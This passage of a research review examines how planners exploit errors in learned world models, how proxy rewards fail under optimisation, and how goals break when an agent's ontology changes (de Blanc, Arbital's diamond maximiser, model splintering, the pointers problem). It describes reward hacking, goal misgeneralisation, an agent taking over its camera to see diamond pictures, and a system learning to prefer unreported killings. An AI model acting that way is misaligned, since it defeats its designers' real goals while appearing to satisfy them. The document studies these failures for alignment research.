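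The search on Wall increasingly selected for the model's errors. At round 10, a candidate plan with a predicted cost 1 unit lower than another's had a true cost 0.85 units lower on average. By round 20, the average difference in true cost was only 0.44 units.

The model's own predictions were almost no help in identifying plans that would fail. Tian and colleagues found that predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones about as well as chance. The predicted end of a failing plan also looked like an ordinary scene. In all but one case on Wall, it was as close to the training data as a real image is. The decoder for the two-room building had the same weakness.

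The failure on Wall came from an error in the released training data. The images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. The model learned both and underestimated how far an action moves the agent's position, so CEM chose actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82%. This was the largest effect they traced to its cause, and it did not come from detail lost in compression. The model's error on held-out data had looked normal, so routine testing would not have exposed the fault.

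### Wrong predictions and misleading distances

A planner can choose badly because the model predicts the wrong code, or because codes that are close together don't reliably represent states that are close in the world. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, distinguished these causes by executing candidate plans and encoding the actual outcomes. If choosing by the distance between codes then yields good plans, the bad choices came from the model's predictions.

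Choosing candidates by the score has an error of 0 if the choice is always the best one and 1 if it is no better than random. In PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a goal in a maze, the world model JEPA-WM had an error of 0.61 with predicted outcomes and 0.06 with real ones, so most of the error came from prediction. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into position, using real outcomes reduced the error only from 0.58 to 0.53. The planner would have chosen badly among its final candidates even with perfect predictions, because the distance between codes did not reflect success in the task.

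Misranking did not always lead to failure. With a small search in PointMaze, the final candidates included a successful plan in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-ranked candidate succeeded in only 56.2%. With a search of 30 rounds of 300 sequences, about three quarters of plans succeeded without replanning, and the top-ranked candidate did no better than a random one from the last round. Replanning after each step raised success to 91%. Because replanning can correct a bad choice before it does much harm, a high success rate is weak evidence that the score ranks plans well.

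Zhang and Li also found that a wider search raised the success rate of a single plan in Push-T from 12.5% to 67.4%. This is compatible with the decline on Wall, because they compared a small search with a large one and did not execute the plan after every round, so they could have missed a peak in success between the two.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with five families of world model in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. They measured how well ranking plans by cost agreed with ranking them by physical distance from the goal, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the model LeWM on Reacher, a task with a jointed arm, replacing predicted outcomes with real ones raised the agreement from 0.46 to 0.98. On Push-T it rose from 0.19 to 0.63. On Cube, the cost was uninformative for all five families even with real outcomes. The plans came from the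 last round of a CEM search and had already passed a similar test, so the cost may still be useful earlier in a search. Tian and colleagues' planner did solve 64% of its Cube problems with LeWM.

Low prediction error can accompany worse planning. When Min and colleagues removed the part of LeWM's training that keeps its codes spread out, prediction error fell about ten-thousandfold, but planning success also fell on every task. The codes had collapsed towards one another, close to Zhu's extreme case of a constant code.

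In healthy models, error shared by all candidate plans was the larger part of the total in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Such error may hardly change the plans' ranking, however large it is. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting only the differences between candidates led to better choices than correcting the shared error, although it left more error in total. In a separate test with LeWM, correcting the shared error worked better in two tasks, so neither kind of error is always the one to fix first. Min and colleagues also carried out 72 training runs with different objectives. Some made the predicted differences between plans more accurate, but the tests did not confirm any further gain in planning success.

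### Predicted and real returns

Other systems learn to estimate a code's value, the total future reward from that point. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these estimates in TD-MPC2, which encodes its observations, plans a few steps ahead in the code, and uses the estimated value for all later reward. Compared with the reward that the learned policy earned over 100 episodes, the estimates were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot that had to stand up, 231% too high for a trotting dog, and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with 61 controls.

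Lin and colleagues attribute the overestimation to how the system collects experience. The planner chooses the actions that go into the training data, but the value estimates are for a separate learned policy. If that policy would take actions that the planner avoids, the system never sees their results and cannot correct its estimates. The overestimation is a measured gap between proxy and reality, but the experiment does not show that compression causes it. An agent with access to full states could overestimate values in the same way.

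Predicted and actual returns do not always differ by much. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing upright, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that this was probably due to the short planning horizon and replanning at every step. That explanation fits the theory in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which derives a safe horizon within which a planner can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation. But one task is too little evidence to conclude that short horizons are enough to prevent large differences in general.

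*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a more complete failure. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, scored a simulated robot's progress at a task called Assemble-Nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. This is proxy failure under optimisation, although the score came from a general-purpose model rather than from the code of a world model.

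### Which remedies help

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies under the same conditions. The table gives the success rates of the final plan without replanning.

| Method | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| CEM alone | 39% | 64% |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% | 61% |
| Stop the search early | 56% | 68% |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 61% | – |
| Check each action against the predicted codes | 64% | 71% |
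| Check the sum of each block of actions | 76% | 79% |
| Retrain on corrected positions | 82% | – |

The penalty for disagreement is a standard way to handle uncertainty. If several predictors give different answers about a plan, the plan has probably gone outside the range of the training data. The penalty helped on Wall, but it can't catch an error that all the predictors share, such as one learned from the same faulty labels.

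Tian and colleagues' own method, the round-trip check, uses a small network to estimate which actions would lead from one predicted code to the next. The planner adds a penalty if the estimate differs from the actions in the plan. These models predict one code for every five actions, and several sequences can have the same result. For example, stepping left and then up ends in the same place as stepping up and then left. The check therefore compares only the sum of the five actions, which explains its advantage over the version that checks every action.

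The round-trip check helped only slightly on Reacher, where actions do not simply add up, raising success from 37% to 41%. It can also hurt where the planner was already sound, as in Push-T with JEPA-WM, where success fell from 67% to 52%. With replanning on Wall, plain CEM reached 88% and the check 89%. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of search rounds on Wall, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%, possibly because a longer search begins to exploit the check as well. On Cube, however, the same change raised success slightly.

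Lin and colleagues keep the learned policy close to the actions in the collected data, without restricting the planner. The system then more often estimates values for situations whose outcomes it has seen. They report large improvements over TD-MPC2, particularly for humanoids with 61 controls. As with Taylor's quantilizer, the policy may miss good actions that nobody has tried.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) tries to repair the world model by asking which of two imagined sequences of events is more realistic. Someone asked which sequence does better at a maze might choose one that passes through a wall. The method asks about places where several copies of the model disagree. In mazes of ten by ten squares, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when questions were chosen uniformly. A program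 that knew the true rules supplied the answers, and people would probably make more mistakes. The main measurements were of prediction error and uncertainty, not the reward earned by an optimised policy, so they show a reduction in the model errors that make exploitation possible rather than in exploitation itself.

Fu and colleagues train TC-WM's encoder so that one part of its task-centred code matches the robot's physical state. They prove that this part can recover the state up to a linear transformation and a shift, so it cannot give two different physical states the same code or jump abruptly between neighbouring ones. The result covers only the robot's own body, and the proof assumes that the learned model reproduces the data distribution exactly and that the matching has succeeded.

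### Encoders that react too much or too little

A small change in an encoder's input can greatly change the code it produces. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann and colleagues tested CLIP, a widely used encoder that gives images and captions comparable codes. They altered each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range, which people can barely see, and CLIP's accuracy at naming images fell to almost zero. Training CLIP further to keep its code stable under such changes restored some of the lost accuracy.

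In a world model, a disturbance can also persist through the model's memory. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) reports an experiment that disturbed one input to a small recurrent model. After one step, the resulting error was 2.26 times as large as in a model without memory. Training on disturbed inputs reduced the effect by 59.5%, and in a model with random components the ratio was only 0.65. These ratios compare two errors in codes, so they do not measure how much the code changed relative to the change in the input. A test of a real DreamerV3 model showed only that its actions changed by some amount. The experiment was a small proof of concept that shows a precondition for proxy failure.

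The opposite error is a code that stays the same when something important changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, produced such cases using an image classifier that can run backwards. They divided its output into the class scores and everything else, combined the class scores of one image with the remaining output of another, and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the class scores of the first.

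In this report's terms, the class scores are the code, and the two images lie in the same fibre. Jacobsen and colleagues found that a fibre can contain images that people would put in different classes. They partly attribute this to the usual training objective, which does not train a network to use all the relevant evidence once some of it is enough to separate the training examples.

Making an encoder less sensitive to small changes can make it more likely to miss changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images of digits that altered which digit people saw. Classifiers trained to ignore small changes were more likely to keep their original answer. An engineer therefore has to specify which small changes matter, which a limit on their size cannot do.

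Modern general-purpose encoders also miss visible differences. Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for pairs of images that CLIP encoded almost identically but another encoder, DINOv2, kept well apart. The pairs differed in plain ways, such as the direction an animal was facing. A reward that depended on that direction would have to change sharply between nearly identical CLIP codes. Tong and colleagues did not optimise such a reward, so their experiment, like the classifier experiments, establishes only a precondition for reward failure.

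### Accurate orbits without Newton's force

A model can predict well without organising its knowledge around the variables people expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' future positions accurately. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula that best fit the transformer's outputs was quite different from Newton's law, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

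The test, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, measures how a model generalises from a few examples of a new task. It does not prove that the information about force is absent. If a model gives accurate positions at three closely spaced times, anyone can estimate the acceleration from them:

(next position − 2 × present position + previous position) / (time step)²

Multiplying this by the planet's mass gives the force. The network's predictions therefore already contained much of what the new task required, but the further training did not use it.

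It is also unclear why the network should have learned about forces, since a network can predict a planet's position by continuing the ellipse of its orbit. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed how such a network receives and predicts positions and added noise during training, after which it learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, so that it could no longer fit a whole orbit, it developed internal variables that corresponded to force. The original failure was therefore not a fixed property of transformers.

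The orbit study suggests a risk in learning rewards from a few labelled examples. If the network generalises using unexpected variables, the reward may be right on the examples and wrong elsewhere. Vafa and colleagues did not train or optimise a reward, so the study shows only a precondition for proxy failure.

### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that produce nearly the same output. Each network draws one picture, such as a skull, by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose pictures they liked and the site bred new ones from them. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, to train others of the same design to copy those pictures.

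The two networks had very different internal organisation. Changing a single weight in the evolved skull network could open and close the mouth while leaving the rest of the face intact, whereas changing one in the trained copy tended to distort several parts of the picture at once. Kumar and colleagues call the trained copy's organisation "fractured" and "entangled", and suggest that large models may be organised this way too.

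That suggestion goes well beyond the evidence. Each network drew only one picture, so training did not push the trained copies to learn how faces vary, while the evolved networks came from a long process of human selection. Training on millions of different images puts different pressures on a network. The comparison also relied largely on people looking at how the pictures changed.

If a reward depends only on a network's outputs, two networks with the same outputs earn the same reward. Their internal differences matter when engineers modify the networks, train them further, or attach a reward to an internal variable. An engineer who rewarded an open mouth through one weight of the evolved network would find no corresponding weight in the trained copy.

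## What happens to a goal when the world model is replaced

The building's reward formula failed when its model changed from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but converting each new reading to Celsius before scoring it would solve the problem. This leaves the goal unchanged and adds a map from the new model to the old one. De Blanc (2011) asks how an agent could find such a map without being told how the two models correspond.

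### De Blanc's method

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of states, and these states play the role of codes. At each step the agent chooses an action, the model moves to another state with some probability, and that state produces a sensor reading. The possible actions and readings depend on the agent's body, so they stay the same when the model changes. The goal is a utility function U₀, which assigns a number to every state of the old model, O₀. The agent now believes that a new model, O₁, describes the world better, but U₀ is not defined on the states of O₁.

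The map, M, runs from the new model to the old one, because U₀ needs an old state as its input. A new state may have no exact counterpart, so M gives each new state j a probability for every old state i. The utility of the new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

U₁(j) = Σᵢ M(i | j) U₀(i)

De Blanc sets three requirements for the map. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the structures are identical, it should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly identical, it should come close to such a matching.

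To find the map, de Blanc adds a second one, N, from the old model to the new, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. The agent can predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the present state into the old model with M, applying the action there, and translating the result back with N. This prediction should be close to the new model's own. Write T₀(a) and T₁(a) for the tables of transition probabilities under action a, and A₀ and A₁ for the tables that give the probability of each reading in each state. Reading the products from right to left, the conditions are

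N T₀(a) M ≈ T₁(a) and M T₁(a) N ≈ T₀(a), for every action a

A₀ M ≈ A₁ and A₁ N ≈ A₀

De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in front of both sensor terms, which makes the matrix dimensions incompatible. The conditions above follow the paper's verbal description. De Blanc calls the maps φ and φ⁻¹, but φ already stands for the encoder here.)

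### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U₀ is 1 for cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

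No pair of maps fits perfectly, because the agent needs three steps to cross the old corridor and four to cross the new one. De Blanc used hill climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that improve the fit. Different starts led to different solutions. The best of ten runs gave this map:

| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
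| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The middle cell of the new corridor counts as half of old cell 2 and half of old cell 3. The translated goal is to stand in cell 5, the right end of the new corridor, as most people would expect.

The fit is still rough in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent is in cell 3 of the new model and steps right, which always takes it to cell 4. The old model, combined with de Blanc's fitted maps, gives only a 36% chance of reaching cell 4, with a 50% chance of reaching cell 5 and a 14% chance of staying in cell 3. The goal still carries over to the new model despite this error because the sensors identify both ends of the corridor.

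A goal in the middle would be a harder test. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 3, which was one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, the cell one step from the right end is cell 4, while cell 3 is still two steps from the left end. The same map gives new cell 4 a utility of 1 and new cell 3 about 0.5, so the agent goes to cell 4. The map happens to preserve the distance to the nearer end. If the owner had chosen the old cell because of a socket two steps from the left end, the agent would now stand in the wrong place.

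De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also doesn't cover agents whose sensors change. In a 2011 discussion thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why the paper used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which treats the two models unequally. Another thought it was premature to look for specific algorithms, because changing one's ontology raises so many unsolved philosophical problems.

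### A perfect fit that loses the goal

A better measure of mismatch would not always help. Suppose an agent is on a ring of four identical cells. It can step clockwise, step anticlockwise or stay put, and its sensors give the same reading everywhere. Its goal is to stand in cell 1, where its owner will come to collect it. Engineers then install a new model, which also has four cells in a ring, but labelled A, B, C and D.

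Four maps now satisfy all of de Blanc's conditions exactly. Cell A can stand for any of the old cells, and that choice fixes the rest, because a clockwise step in one model has to match a clockwise step in the other. (The option to stay put rules out four mirror-image maps that would otherwise fit, because it forces N to undo M exactly.) The map determines whether the goal becomes A, B, C or D. Hill climbing would return whichever of the four maps its random start led to, with a perfect score each time. Averaging over all four would give every cell a utility of 1/4, so the agent would have no reason to move.

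Changing the divergence makes no difference here, because all four maps fit exactly. They tie because only structure is allowed to count, and the ring's structure is the same from every cell. If one cell had a distinctive reading, only one map would fit. A record of where the agent stood when the model changed would also be enough to pick one, but de Blanc's fit doesn't use such a record. Few real environments are as symmetrical as this ring, and later work gives conditions that guarantee a translation, but a good fit alone does not show that the goal has kept its meaning.

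### The diamond maximiser

In the corridor and the ring, both models describe the same kind of thing, but new physics can change the kinds of things a model contains. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates this with an imaginary program that has unlimited computing power and tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. It measures the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The entry uses this goal because its crisp definition keeps the complexity of human values out of the problem.

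Two difficulties remain. People may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, because there may be something more fundamental than quarks that nobody has discovered. The entry calls this the unknown substrate. Or people may know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find it in the program's model, which is the problem of unknown representation. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, shows how serious the second problem can be. AIXI considers every computer program that could produce its observations. One of those programs may contain an accurate model of every atom nearby, but there is no general rule for reading the number of diamonds out of an arbitrary program.

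Engineers could try to avoid this by restricting the agent to hypotheses in a format they understand. Suppose it considers only universes made of classical atoms, and each hypothesis lists every atom's element and the atoms it is bonded to. The program can then easily measure the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

But the real universe is not made of classical atoms, and the agent will eventually see the results of quantum experiments. It cannot conclude that its physics is wrong, because it has no other physics to consider. According to Arbital, the simplest remaining explanation would probably be an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the simulation. Nobody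 knows how it would try to do this, but there is no reason to expect it to produce diamonds in the real one.

Allowing the agent to believe in quantum physics is not enough to fix this. Suppose it assigns a probability q to quantum universes, but its utility function finds no type-6 atoms in them and returns the same number u for all of them. The expected utility of an action a is

q u + (1 − q) × (expected diamond after a, if the universe is made of classical atoms)

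The term q u is the same for every action, so it has no effect on the choice. Even if the agent is 99.9999999% sure that the universe is quantum, it acts entirely on the remaining one-in-a-billion chance that it is not. Arbital points out that not believing in quark universes and not caring about them lead to the same behaviour.

### What rebinding would require

A sensible diamond maximiser would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and keep maximising diamonds. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says that nobody has proposed a formula for it. De Blanc's map does something similar for small models, but only by comparing whole models state by state.

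The entry suggests that rebinding would need the agent's hypotheses to be in a language in which people, or a program, can find objects and their causes. It would also need a description of the goal that still works when the lowest level of the model changes, such as "things bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement". A program could then search for diamond again after every update. Such descriptions are easy to get wrong. This one also fits silicon crystals, whose atoms have the same arrangement.

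The agent would also need to reason at several levels at once, as engineers do when they think about wings in one calculation and atoms in another. It will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovers what lies beneath quarks, and that change could just as easily leave the old formula without its input.

When a description fits several things, Arbital recommends that the agent ask the programmers rather than optimise a mixture of the candidates. But the agent also has to find the programmers in its new model, and if it defines them as made of classical atoms, it faces the same problem again.

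### When a new category decides a question of value

Arbital's more detailed description of carbon specifies six protons, six neutrons and six electrons. This includes carbon-12 but excludes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons. The older theory had a single category, carbon, so the original goal doesn't settle whether carbon-14 should count. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds, so someone who wants diamond for its hardness would probably include it, but someone who wants diamonds to last might not, because half of any carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

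The same thing happens with the category "person". People who have only ever thought about whole human minds can treat it as all or nothing. Once they describe minds by their parts and abilities, they find that chimpanzees have only some of these. Chimpanzees can plan and, according to Arbital, show empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortices and no recursive language. Even people who agreed on these facts would still have to decide how much a chimpanzee's interests matter. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions would settle that question, perhaps without anyone noticing.

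A rebinding formula therefore has to carry the goal over to the clear cases, such as ordinary carbon, and identify the cases that the old goal never covered. No amount of data about carbon-14 is enough for the second task, because the missing information is about what the owner wants.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls the general problem "model splintering". In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he describes it as the breakdown of the features or concepts underlying a goal. His example is the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. When physicists abandoned the ether, the results they had derived from it did not all become false, but they had to extend those results to a new framework.

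Splintering often happens because features that used to occur together no longer do. Suppose a sorting robot has only ever seen smooth red cubes and furry blue eggs, and earns 1 point for each cube it puts in a bin. Rewards for red objects, for smooth objects and for cubes all fit its experience perfectly, as does any weighted average of the three. Then a red, furry egg arrives, like the one in Armstrong's *"Generalised" models*. The reward for colour gives it 1 point, the rewards for texture and shape give it none, and a weighted average can give it anything in between.

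Adding detail to a model does not always splinter a goal. If the robot learns to distinguish two shades of red, and every red object is still a smooth cube, all the candidate rewards still agree. Armstrong's definition compares only reasonably simple extensions of the old reward. If it also allowed contrived ones, such as a reward for every cube except one particular cube, any new object would splinter any goal. What counts as simple is partly a matter of judgement.

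In Newton's theory, for example, an object has one mass. In relativity, its rest mass stays the same while its total energy, which physicists can also express as a mass, rises with its speed. For a 1,000-kilogram spacecraft travelling at 10 kilometres per second, the two masses differ by about half a milligram. At 60% of the speed of light, they differ by 250 kilograms. An agent trying to keep the spacecraft's mass below a limit could ignore the distinction at ordinary speeds but not at very high ones.

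### A test in a video game

In concept extrapolation, Armstrong's proposed remedy, the system first generates several ways to extend its goal and then chooses among them. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a simple video game where an agent has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere.

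The standard agent trained on 100,000 levels. The remedy, a program called ACE, also recorded images from the first 50 steps of each of 50 test levels, without any information about rewards there. It compared these with the training images to produce two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at one typical image for each, which takes one bit of information. A "prudent" version skipped this choice and maximised the average of the two rewards. All the agents then played 50,000 new levels.

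| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent did hardly better than one that just kept moving right, and Armstrong and colleagues show the standard agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. With one human choice, ACE got the coin in 12.6 percentage points more of the levels, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of them. The test had no comparison with an agent that received the true reward in the test levels, so it is unclear how many of these misses came from a wrong goal and how many from difficult levels. ACE is also proprietary, and its developers ran the test.

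The prudent version did fairly well because an agent can often get the coin and reach the end in the same run. On the ring, where the four candidate goals are mutually exclusive, the average was useless. The results fit Arbital's advice to ask people about an ambiguity instead of optimising a mixture.

A simpler remedy worked in the same game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and then varied the coin's position during training. When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. But designers can only do this if they know in advance which features that occur together in training will later occur separately, and can give rewards for the new combinations.

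*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) applies a similar two-stage method to classifiers. The system first learns two classifiers that both label the training examples correctly but disagree as much as possible on new, unlabelled examples. Someone then chooses between them. In some tests, an irrelevant feature predicts the right label perfectly in training, so a classifier can make no training errors and still have learned the wrong feature.

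All of these experiments changed the environment but kept the same kinds of input. None replaced a world model and translated the old goal into the new model's terms. They are evidence that a system can find different interpretations of a goal and that a little human feedback can decide between them, at least when there are only two and people can see the difference in a picture.

### Defining the goal on sensor readings

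A goal defined on an agent's sensor readings would not need translating, because the readings stay the same when the agent's model changes. AIXI works this way, maximising a reward that arrives through an input channel. De Blanc considers this option but rejects it because designers care about the environment, and any signal is only a proxy for it that the agent may try to manipulate. In Arbital's example, an agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds builds a machine that takes control of its camera and shows it such pictures.

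A reward defined on present readings must give the same value to all states in a fibre, that is, all states with the same reading. For the agent in the corridor, this would be harmless as long as its sensors worked, because one reading identifies the right end. On the ring, every cell gives the same reading, so such a reward could not express the goal.

Sensor readings can also serve as evidence about the goal instead of being the goal. A commenter on Arbital's entry argues that a system able to learn from experience what "programmer" means could use the same method again after its model of physics changes, so its idea of a programmer would adjust along with its other beliefs. The commenter attributes the whole problem to the diamond example, which leads people to write the goal directly in the agent's ontology. This is a serious objection to treating rebinding as a separate problem, but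 it depends on a learning method that picks out programmers rather than, say, the images they produce. The commenter accepts that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is difficult.

### Agents that never change their ontology

Another reply is that a consistent agent never has an ontological crisis. If designers give it a fixed range of hypotheses and define its utility on all of them, evidence can only shift probability among them. A hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes. The agent may become confused or find odd explanations for what it sees, but its utility function always has an input.

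This is correct, and the diamond maximiser restricted to classical atoms is such an agent. Its utility function never breaks down, but it stops referring to the diamonds its designers had in mind, so the designers still face the same failure. De Blanc's suggestion for practical use also comes close to a fixed range of hypotheses. A programmer would define utility on one understandable model, and software would have to translate it correctly to a whole family of other models before anyone switched the agent on.

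A fixed range of hypotheses also does not help when engineers replace the model themselves. They can usually train a new reward predictor instead, using situations whose true reward they know. The new reward will be right on those examples, but elsewhere it can go wrong in all the ways that any learned proxy can.

### One problem or several

In the philosophy master's thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that people have been treating several problems as one. Some changes make a model more detailed, while others change the environment or the social context without changing the level of detail. Pärnpuu ranks the changes that add detail by difficulty.

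The easiest cases are those where a bridge law connects the old terms to the new ones. The standard example is the law for heat, which also solves the case of the building whose new model contains only molecules. The average kinetic energy of the molecules determines a room's temperature, so 20 °C corresponds to a typical speed of about 511 metres per second for nitrogen. A program can compute each room's temperature from the molecules' speeds and pass it to the old formula.

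According to Pärnpuu, a goal is harder to carry over to a new model when many different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level thing. Different patterns of brain activity can all be pain, and different combinations of genes can produce blue eyes. However, many arrangements of molecules also produce the same temperature, and a map from the new model to the old one can assign them all the same value. Pain is harder to map because nobody can state the rule for which patterns of brain activity count as pain. Pärnpuu similarly says that an agent that knew of only one combination of genes for blue eyes would not realise it was missing others.

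Pärnpuu thinks the hardest cases are those where the two theories share no concepts. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, he counts the move from Newton to Einstein among them. This seems too pessimistic for an agent's goal. At ordinary speeds, the spacecraft's two masses differ by less than a billionth, whatever "mass" means in each theory, so a goal about mass has a clear translation. Choosing between the two masses becomes difficult only when they differ noticeably.

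Some goals refer to things that don't exist in the new world model. Suppose a machine's designers believe that witches cause disease and tell it to get rid of witches. If its new model contains bacteria but no witches, the best translation of the goal depends on why the designers wanted to get rid of witches. If they wanted people to be healthy, the machine should get rid of the bacteria that cause disease, but the original goal did not mention health.

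Pärnpuu also reproduces a ranking of possible outcomes that Armstrong published in 2011. Complete breakdown ranks as harmless, because an agent that can no longer make sense of the world can do little in it. The most dangerous outcome is a new goal that resembles the old one but contains many errors, because people would struggle to notice the change. The argument for this ranking is informal, but the Fahrenheit building and the ring illustrate how some errors are harder to notice than others. An owner would notice a building at −7 °C within hours, while an agent waiting in the wrong cell of a ring looks the same as one waiting in the right cell.

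In 2016, Pärnpuu thought this was not yet a practical problem, because programmers could step in whenever a model changed. According to Arbital, the problem should likewise be avoidable for systems whose representations people understand and which change slowly enough for people to check. The usual examples may make the problem look easier than it is. Bayesian Investor complains in *Ontological Crises* (2018) that writers tend to choose cases where people can see fairly clearly how they would want to resolve the crisis.

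### How people cope

People have changed their theories of the world many times without losing all their goals, so how they did it might suggest a solution. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, doubts that they have really solved the problem. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model that contains coins, furniture and people. When a prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, the robot crashes, because its utility function takes a list of objects as input and the new model contains only particles.

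Wei Dai argues that humans have models much like the robot's original one. These models divide the world into oneself, other people and "dumb matter", and human values apply to these categories. Pain, for instance, works like a label attached to a person in the model, a label that particle physics doesn't have, so values look like functions of latent variables in human minds. Selfishness is also easy to define in a model with an object marked "self", but very hard to define for a list of particles.

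When people learn physics, they keep their old model of the world, with their values still defined on it, and add rules for when to use the new model. An engineer can calculate the stresses in a bridge from modern physics and still think of the people crossing it as people. Wei Dai considers this a clever arrangement because nobody has to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. A machine could copy it by predicting with the new model and scoring outcomes with the old one, but it would need a way to translate the new model's predictions into the old model's terms, which people do without being able to say how.

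The encyclopaedia of LessWrong, the online forum where Wei Dai's essay appeared, gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. Wei Dai thinks it is a mild one at most, because a world with people, matter and no gods is very similar to a world with people, matter and one god. A commenter replied that the change is large for anyone who bases every duty on God's will, because they are left with no duties. Pärnpuu's example of a Christian who loses her faith falls between these views. She keeps helping the poor but has to find another reason to do so.

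Wei Dai hopes that a single general method might solve many of these problems. He also thinks it possible that no principled translation exists, because evolution put human models together piecemeal. He expects the present arrangement to fail if people become able to run copies of their minds on computers or merge with one another. One reader of the essay gave the example of someone who wants to weigh everybody's views equally. If a voter makes a thousand copies of herself before an election, the rule of one vote per person no longer determines how many votes she has.

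## Locating what people value inside an AI system's model

Wei Dai's coin-collecting robot had to carry its own goal from an old model into a new one. An AI system that works for people has a harder task, because people's goals refer to things in their own model of the world, while the system plans with a different model, which may predict far better. The system has to infer the human model from what people say and do, and perhaps from their brain activity.

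### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) explains the difficulty using an idealised person who always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Her model is a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. Most of the variables are latent, meaning that she infers them instead of observing them directly. For example, her eyes receive light, and she infers that it comes from a tree or a car. Her utility depends on these inferred things and hardly at all on the light. She wants her neighbour to be happy, but what looks like a smile may be a grimace of pain.

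She also cares about the real thing, not her estimate of it. Suppose she pays a company to engrave her name on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If a technician omits the name, she will probably never find out, but she still won't have got what she wanted. So her utility can depend on facts she will never learn.

A system that ignores this difference can go badly wrong. In Wentworth's main example, an AI system shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide takes place in a country that rarely makes the news. If the pictures don't show it, she ranks that world as high as an otherwise identical peaceful one, because the two worlds produce the same pictures. She ranks other worlds low because their pictures include news reports of mass graves. The system could conclude that she objects to mass graves in the news, and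 then choose worlds where killings go unreported.

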